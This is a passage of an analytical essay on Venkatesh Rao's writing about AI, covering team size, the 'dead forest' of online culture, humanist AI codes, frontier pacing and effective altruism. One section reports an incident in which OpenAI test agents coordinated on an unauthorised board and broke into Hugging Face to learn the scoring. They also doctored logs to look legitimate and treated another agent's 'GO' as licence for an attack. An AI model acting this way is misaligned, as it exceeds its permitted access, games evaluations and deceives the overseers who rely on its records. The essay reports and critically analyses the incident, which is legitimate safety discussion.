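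The comparison with computer chips is weakest on orchestration. Billions of transistors are useful together because they are nearly identical and engineers know how to wire them up. Rao has good evidence that the unit is shrinking, but he relies mostly on examples and hope to argue that the smaller units can be coordinated. A person who can finish a job with ChatGPT also has less reason to ring a colleague, so miniaturisation might reduce cooperation between people.

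Still, this is one of the easier ideas to test. If it is right, the teams that start companies or write software should keep getting smaller, and larger groups should begin to do creative work together. Rao says human creativity now falls to nearly nothing in groups of more than about 12 people. The second change would be much stronger evidence, because teams could also shrink if AI were just replacing some of their members.

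### From a dark forest to a dead one

Ten months later Rao was more pessimistic about whether strangers would keep meeting at all. The term "dark forest" comes from the novelist Liu Cixin, who imagined a universe where every civilisation hides because any that reveals itself is destroyed. Yancey Strickler applied it to the internet, where people had moved from public platforms to group chats, invitation-only forums and newsletters because speaking in public had become dangerous.

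In *Dead Forest Theory*, published on 5 July 2026 in the AI-assisted section, Rao claims that this retreat has become irreversible. People in a dark forest chose not to speak to everyone, but in a dead forest they no longer can, because each private group has built up its own history, jokes and assumptions. An outsider who read a group's messages would still not share its sense of the present. He compares these groups to black holes, which books, talks and public essays circle without revealing what goes on inside. Politicians, brands and influencers keep performing in what he calls a zombie public, which is highly visible but no longer gives strangers a common picture of events.

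In this scheme, AI is the faint radiation. Developers trained their models mostly on what Rao calls the "fossil public", the books, forums and websites that people produced before the retreat had gone so far. He thinks this is why a model can seem to know everything and still feel lifeless. He argues that better engineering won't fix this, because the important conversations now happen where no model can observe them.

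That last claim is too strong. Companies already connect models to their internal messages and documents, so a model can read and help with a private conversation even if no one trains on the text. Old public text is also more useful than "fossil" suggests. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026), a mathematician at Ohio State University, describes people pasting a published open problem into a current model, adding some encouragement and waiting an hour or two while it works on a solution.

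Rao also defends the black-hole comparison in a way that means no leak could count as evidence against it. Leaked messages seem to show that information gets out, but he answers that leaked material never fully crossed the boundary. Many people also belong to several groups and carry news between them, which he acknowledges but treats as occasional.

Rao blames the collapse on recommendation algorithms, surveillance, culture wars, the pandemic and remote work, not on AI, which he says arrived late and recycled what was left. In *Culture Becomes a Dark Forest*, Hoel (2026) says nearly the opposite, that scientists, writers and mathematicians now live in a dark forest "all thanks to AI". Anderson's example shows how that could happen. When a mathematician publishes a list of good open problems, anyone with an AI subscription can now try to solve them.

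The two accounts are partly compatible. Rao is right that the general retreat began well before language models, and he grants that AI makes public writing more valuable to collect and less rewarding to produce. But if Hoel is right about who is most exposed, mathematicians, whose posts can be turned into theorems, should be withdrawing faster than amateur gardeners. Comparing the two groups would be more informative than another count of how much text appears online.

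Rao warns that each addition of AI-generated public text thins out the living culture that future models could learn from, but he does so in an AI-assisted public essay. Two months later he made AI part of everything he publishes in the newsletter. His July warning also treats public culture as a dwindling stock on which AI depends. That is hard to reconcile with *Cognitive Mercantilism*, the October essay in which he mocks people who treat intelligence as a stock.

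Rao does not think this public can recover, but he thinks people could still grow a new one. He sets out six challenges that he says need real invention, including media that keep bringing strangers together, politics in which a remark is not automatically a declaration of loyalty, and AI that learns from living culture without using it up. These are so general that they are hard to argue with. His forecast is hard to test for the same reason, since if a lively public forum appeared next year, he could call it a new public rather than a recovery of the old one.

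Rao returned to the forest image on 6 November 2026 with "Descent into the Computational Sublime", subtitled "From Dark Forest to Strange Forest Through the Hardness Wars". In computing, "hardness" means how difficult a problem is to solve, so the essay apparently adds computational difficulty to his account.

### Anti-humanist but not anti-human

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which limits how the company's own models may behave, as Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*. The headline of KIRO 7's *Microsoft’s new ‘Humanist AI’ rules ban weapons, demand human control* (2026) gives two of the main provisions. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) liked the draft and quoted its premise that "people matter more than AI". He read the draft as rejecting the idea that AI could ever be humanity's peer.

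Rao evidently disliked Microsoft's code. Five days later he published "Humanism without (All) Humans", and in the subtitle he accused "Microsoft Humanism" of putting "corporate muscle" behind "an overweening class of bad AI philosophies". He says he first met the phenomenon in the title about a decade earlier, at a workshop he gave in Zurich on software taking over other industries, so his complaint is older than the code. The title suggests that the phenomenon is people speaking for humanity while leaving part of it out, which would make it related to the second mercantilist belief, that elites must govern the less intelligent for their own good.

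Rao calls himself anti-humanist but not anti-human. His essay *We Are the Robots*, written some time after *Fear of Oozification*, is the best guide to the distinction, though it uses neither term. In it, he argues that machines attract people more than they alienate them. Dancers have long copied puppets and machinery because they liked how these moved. He thinks we feel most at home with machines about as complex as our picture of ourselves, look down on simpler ones and fear more complex ones. His example is the Second World War fighter plane, which enthusiasts find easier to identify with than a flimsy early biplane or a smooth modern flying wing.

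That picture of ourselves is much simpler than we are, and it changes. Rao thinks people mostly settle on one between the ages of 15 and 35, using the machines around them as a mirror, and then mistake it for human nature. When a later technology lets people live in more complicated ways, their elders see dehumanisation. On this reading, an anti-humanist refuses to use one generation's self-image to decide what technology may do to us, and need not wish people harm.

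Rao's claim that our idea of the human keeps changing doesn't refute Microsoft's view that people matter more than AI. One can hold both, because the first is about how people understand themselves and the second is about whose interests come first. If people can adapt to nearly any machine, Rao also needs another way to tell when a machine has made their lives worse. He might use suffering or loss of freedom, but a humanist would probably use the same criteria.

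A humanist does not have to want what Microsoft wants. Microsoft AI's earlier text, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, accepted the prospect of superintelligence and argued that everyone would have to keep containing and aligning it "constantly, in perpetuity". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) objects to the word "superhuman" because it quietly erases what is most important about being human. Rao had rejected the same word in 2022 as philosophical nonsense, but he wants to loosen the idea of the human that Vallor wants to protect.

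Rao's account of generations implies that young people will take to AI more readily than their elders and form a richer idea of themselves around it, but only if they think the world is improving and technology is helping. Otherwise many will turn reactionary, and he already saw signs of this in Generation Z. Measuring only whether young people like AI wouldn't test this prediction, because the condition could explain any result. Surveying them about both AI and whether the world is getting better could test it, because those who think it is should like AI noticeably more.

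## Alignment, the Hugging Face incident and the pace of AI

In *What if bigger models, like bigger stars, fail faster?*, an AI-assisted essay from 7 December 2025, Rao argued that AI models would wear out faster as they grew. He expected the biggest ones to disappoint the people paying for them. Commentators were asking whether OpenAI had become too big to fail, because cloud companies and chip makers had invested so heavily based on its plans, but Rao thought this financial risk was the lesser problem.

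Rao reasoned that the supply of good text, code and images grows slowly, while companies had increased the size of their models and the computing power behind them by orders of magnitude. He argued that a much larger model trained on slightly more data overfits, meaning that it learns the data too closely, including its slang, accidents and passing biases. As culture and software changed, he expected a small model to become outdated gradually and a large one to fail suddenly, after its precise-sounding answers had persuaded people to take bigger risks. Companies might then spend decades paying for data centres and models that were useful only briefly. He saw "4D video", recordings of three-dimensional space over time, as a way to avoid this, because the physical world keeps producing new data.

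The forecast follows from his 2023 view that intelligence is a property of data. If that is right, extra computing power can't help much once data runs short.

In 2026 progress sped up instead. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) draws on a METR investigation of Anthropic to conclude that the company's models are probably improving at least twice as fast as they did in any sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Rao had assumed that better models needed more of the world's data. His forecast left out improvements from better research, some of which AI was now doing.

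Cotra's evidence doesn't test the claim that large models go stale faster than small ones. Someone could test it by taking a large and a small model trained up to the same date and tracking how quickly each one's answers go out of date. Rao's financial worry concerns decades, so one year can't settle it either. But by September Anthropic had managed two profitable quarters in a row, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

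### Walter Mitty and the robot's religion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. During the test, about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation began exchanging messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

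METR published its investigation in late August. Some commentators saw the beginnings of a machine civilisation, while others saw an ordinary security failure. On 31 August Rao responded with *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses*, in which he argues that both sides got carried away and names two effects after old short stories.

Rao's Mitty effect occurs when a thin but real clue reminds people of a familiar story, and they then mistake details of the story for evidence. The name refers to James Thurber's "The Secret Life of Walter Mitty" (1939), in which a timid man passes a hospital and imagines himself a great surgeon. The hospital is real, but the rest comes from adventure stories.

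The QT effect comes from Isaac Asimov's "Reason" (1941). QT-1, a robot nicknamed Cutie, runs a solar power station in space. It decides that mere humans can't have made it, worships the station's energy converter as "the Master" and converts the other robots. Two engineers fail to argue it out of this religion, then discover that Cutie runs the station perfectly because serving the Master requires the right maintenance. A system shows the QT effect when it acts competently on a false account of why its actions work. Each success then seems to confirm the account, so failure may never correct an account that began as a Mitty effect.

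Rao's best evidence is what the agents said and did. They had already worked out how to produce answers that the test would accept. Then they read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would inspect records of their work and reject a correct answer obtained in the wrong way. Agents that had seen an illicit answer called themselves "poisoned", and large groups began altering logs and making their work look legitimate.

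In another case, an agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face would do unauthorised harm. When a second agent posted "GO", the first took this as authorisation and went ahead, although only its description of the situation had changed. Rao concludes that the words agents write to themselves and each other can steer what they do, even when the words are false. He suggests testing this by altering an agent's running commentary while keeping everything else roughly the same, to see whether its actions change.

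The QT effect fits the agents less well because their theory of the scorer led them to pursue something that did not exist, while Cutie's religion kept the station running. Rao applies the effect mainly to the agents' vocabulary. Words such as "collective" and "sacrifice" may have helped them divide up work, whether or not the agents had anything like loyalty.

Rao finds the same habits among the people who explained the incident. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared two of the agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running AI newsletter, saw the incident as a striking confirmation of what rationalists had predicted. According to Rao, Mowshowitz even found good reasoning in the agents' mistake, because a well-designed test would have included the check they imagined. Rao objects that a theory can't be refuted if its supporters count both right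 and wrong guesses in its favour. METR's investigators had a related problem because there was too much material for people to read, so they used other AI agents to analyse it. They warned that these agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were studying.

Rao is only slightly less critical of the sceptics. The security engineer Heidy Khlaaf stressed that OpenAI had put unusually persistent agents, with reduced safeguards, into a poorly isolated system. Rao accepts this, but adds that if better security prevents a repeat, it will show that ordinary precautions work, not that nothing new happened. He would fix the security mistakes, give many agents a safe message board and see whether they organise themselves again.

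That experiment would be more useful than further commentary, including Rao's. He also used two familiar stories, wrote with an AI model and relied on other people's reading of the records.

### The incident as a warning

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the incident was a serious warning even though nobody was hurt. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says the agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Milder versions had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he refuses to treat the incident as one company's failure.

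Rao warns against phrases like "fanatically devoted". He would prefer to say that an agent spent its remaining computing budget on an experiment that could only help later agents. But most of Amodei's warning can also be stated plainly. It requires agents that coordinate, attack targets nobody gave them and become more capable. Rao grants that these agents were very good hackers, clearly planned for themselves and organised themselves to some extent. He thinks nobody has demonstrated an agent inventing an ultimate goal of its own. The agents did not need such a goal to break into another company, because they were trying to score well on a test.

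If Rao is right about the imaginary scorer, the incident may be more worrying than the civilisation story suggests. A company can try to anticipate what its agents will do to meet a task's real rules, but anticipating which rules they will make up is much harder.

Amodei's forecast is less well supported than his account of what went wrong. Khlaaf argues that nobody can judge an attacker's ability without considering the defences, and OpenAI's were poor. Agents that broke out of one badly secured test might not get nearly as far against the whole internet, though they would also be more capable by then.

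### Slower in order to go faster

Amodei's remedy is frontier pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast the most capable models advance without stopping them. The idea predates his essay. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed a letter saying that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). On 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Amodei's essay appeared the following weekend.

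Rao argued for pacing that same weekend, on 13 September, in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*. Accelerationists want technology to advance faster, which seems to conflict with pacing. The subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying that people who don't rush make fewer mistakes and finish sooner. Rao evidently argues that controlling the pace would get us further in the end, presumably because there would be fewer breakdowns to recover from.

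Amodei bases his argument on the danger of AI and gives two reasons for concern. One is the Hugging Face incident. The other is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and that this pace could exceed anyone's ability to understand and control it. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but that the same delay would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too simple to learn much from. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

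He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this already.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying them.

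Amodei also wants the benefits of AI, and he says companies need not lose their commercial advantage by pacing its development. Unlike an accelerationist, he would have reason to support a delay that made AI safer without making it arrive sooner, and this is where he would differ from Rao.

Rao's position is less eccentric than his title suggests. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi says that most people who signed the July letter want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to, but want to avoid a far more extreme burst of speed. The word "pacing" is also vague enough to attract people who want different things. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. Karpf asks who would set the pace. He notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's proposal, and objects to letting the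 industry police itself, particularly under the head of the company that is winning the race.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. It is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Short waits fit Rao's slogan, because a company could easily recover two weeks by catching one serious mistake, but they are a modest start towards the year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

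### Rao and the rationalists

Four days after making his case for pacing, Rao published *EA Safety*, about the people who had worried about AI longest. Its subtitle is "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems." EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.

Rao has known the rationalist community for nearly twenty years. His blog Ribbonfarm began at about the same time as Overcoming Bias, the blog from which the community grew. The two blogs shared many readers, and a few rationalists wrote guest posts for Rao. In 2014 the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander drew a map of the blogs around the movement and put Ribbonfarm in a corner marked "postrationalist".

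Rao calls his rationalist acquaintances "friends with footnotes". He likes them and thinks they have at least as much integrity as he has, but he doesn't accept their basic ideas and has mostly avoided arguing about them in public. He believes they see him as a harmless, sometimes annoying clown, and says he used to see them in much the same way. This account plays down his 2022 essay on hyperanthropomorphism, in which he attacked the reasoning behind their greatest fear.

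In *EA Safety*, Rao criticizes a larger target, which he calls the EA formation. It includes effective altruism and rationalism, longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now), research on existential risk, AI safety and governance, and parts of the AI industry. The formation has no formal membership, and Rao counts people as part of it if its ideas and methods have shaped how they act. He thinks most of its aims are good, but he objects that it combines very abstract moral reasoning, with little grounding in observation, and a strong urge to act on the results.

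Rao distinguishes doubt within a model from doubt about the model. A forecaster who lowers their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 80 to 60 percent is expressing doubt within the model, which Rao thinks the formation is very good at. Doubt about the model would mean asking whether the forecaster has described the danger properly, whether the right things count as valuable, and who gave forecasters the job of setting priorities. It might mean admitting that another discipline or culture sees something the forecast cannot represent. Rationalists often open essays with an "epistemic status" stating how confident they are. Rao prefers a parody by his former co-blogger Sarah Perry, "clown on fire, jumping out of an airplane", and says it probably describes his own default.

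The distinction is a good one, and a familiar defence of effective altruism illustrates it. Defenders can cite *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and two other philosophers, as a sign of doubt about the model. The book discusses how to act when we don't know which moral theory is true. It mainly proposes giving each theory a probability and, where possible, weighing the theories on a common scale. Rao could answer that this turns the larger doubt, about the model, back into the smaller one, since he thinks some values share no scale and that analysts should then claim less authority.

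He is less convincing when he suggests that the fault belongs especially to this movement, because in his own 2022 essay he left little room for doubt about his model of minds.

### What effective altruists can answer

*Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) is the best published defence of effective altruism, though it answers hostile press coverage and the Trump administration rather than Rao. Olvera argues that people judge the movement by its loudest minority. Many members, even in AI safety, do not think AI will kill everyone. The movement has also paid for mosquito nets, malaria medicine and childhood vaccinations, which the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates have saved about 340,000 lives.

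That is a fair answer to the charge that the whole formation neglects evidence. It is a weaker answer to Rao's worry about AI, because nobody can run a trial to measure the risk of human extinction. His definition also puts the bednet programmes and the AI companies in one formation, so he needs to show that they share a fault as well as some friends and funders.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) discusses the forecasts themselves, again replying to sceptics in general. He sets out three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far better than the best humans at almost everything, and that the world will then change very fast. Each claim includes a direction, a speed and a scale. Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss them as charlatanism, partly because AI pioneers and people with impressive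 forecasting records take them seriously.

Rao's criticism applies more to the speed of AI progress than to its direction. Cotra's evidence that AI is accelerating AI research supports the direction. But Cotra also extrapolates the trend and gets superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Doubt about the model matters most in that step, because the result depends on whether compounding is the right description. Cotra calls the extrapolation "naive", so at least one person close to the formation has this kind of doubt.

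Connor Williams (2026) shares Rao's alarm about effective altruism's influence but wants humanists to take the lead. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Rao is unlikely to welcome Williams's solution, since he published an attack on Microsoft's humanism two days after *EA Safety*.

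### What changed after 2022

In 2022 Rao treated the dangers of AI as ordinary engineering risks, and in 2023 he promised to resist any regulation that would shut down technology out of fear. By September 2026 he was arguing for control over the pace of the most advanced models. This doesn't break his promise, since pacing is not a shutdown, but his earlier essays gave little reason to expect him to support such restraint. He had also accepted that text-trained agents could plan, organise and break into real companies. His 2022 argument suggested that such systems would be clumsy outside closed games, though he might reply that computer networks are unusually game-like.

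Rao's objection to the idea of superintelligence has hardly changed. He repeated it in *Our Eukaryotic Moment* the day before the pacing essay, and in October he criticised AI panic in *Cognitive Mercantilism*. In the Mitty essay, however, he says that rationalists may arrive at excellent safety policy even if part of their theory is wrong, much as Cutie kept the station running. He calls strong isolation, close monitoring and distrust of what agents say about themselves sensible precautions. On that reasoning, he can support pacing alongside people whose explanation of the danger he rejects.

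Better models changed Amodei's mind. Rao recognises how capable the Hugging Face agents were, but he gives a different reason for now taking the EA formation seriously, which is that it has become "too big and consequential to safely ignore". He is talking about the movement's power, and someone could agree with him about that without thinking AI any more dangerous than he did in 2022.
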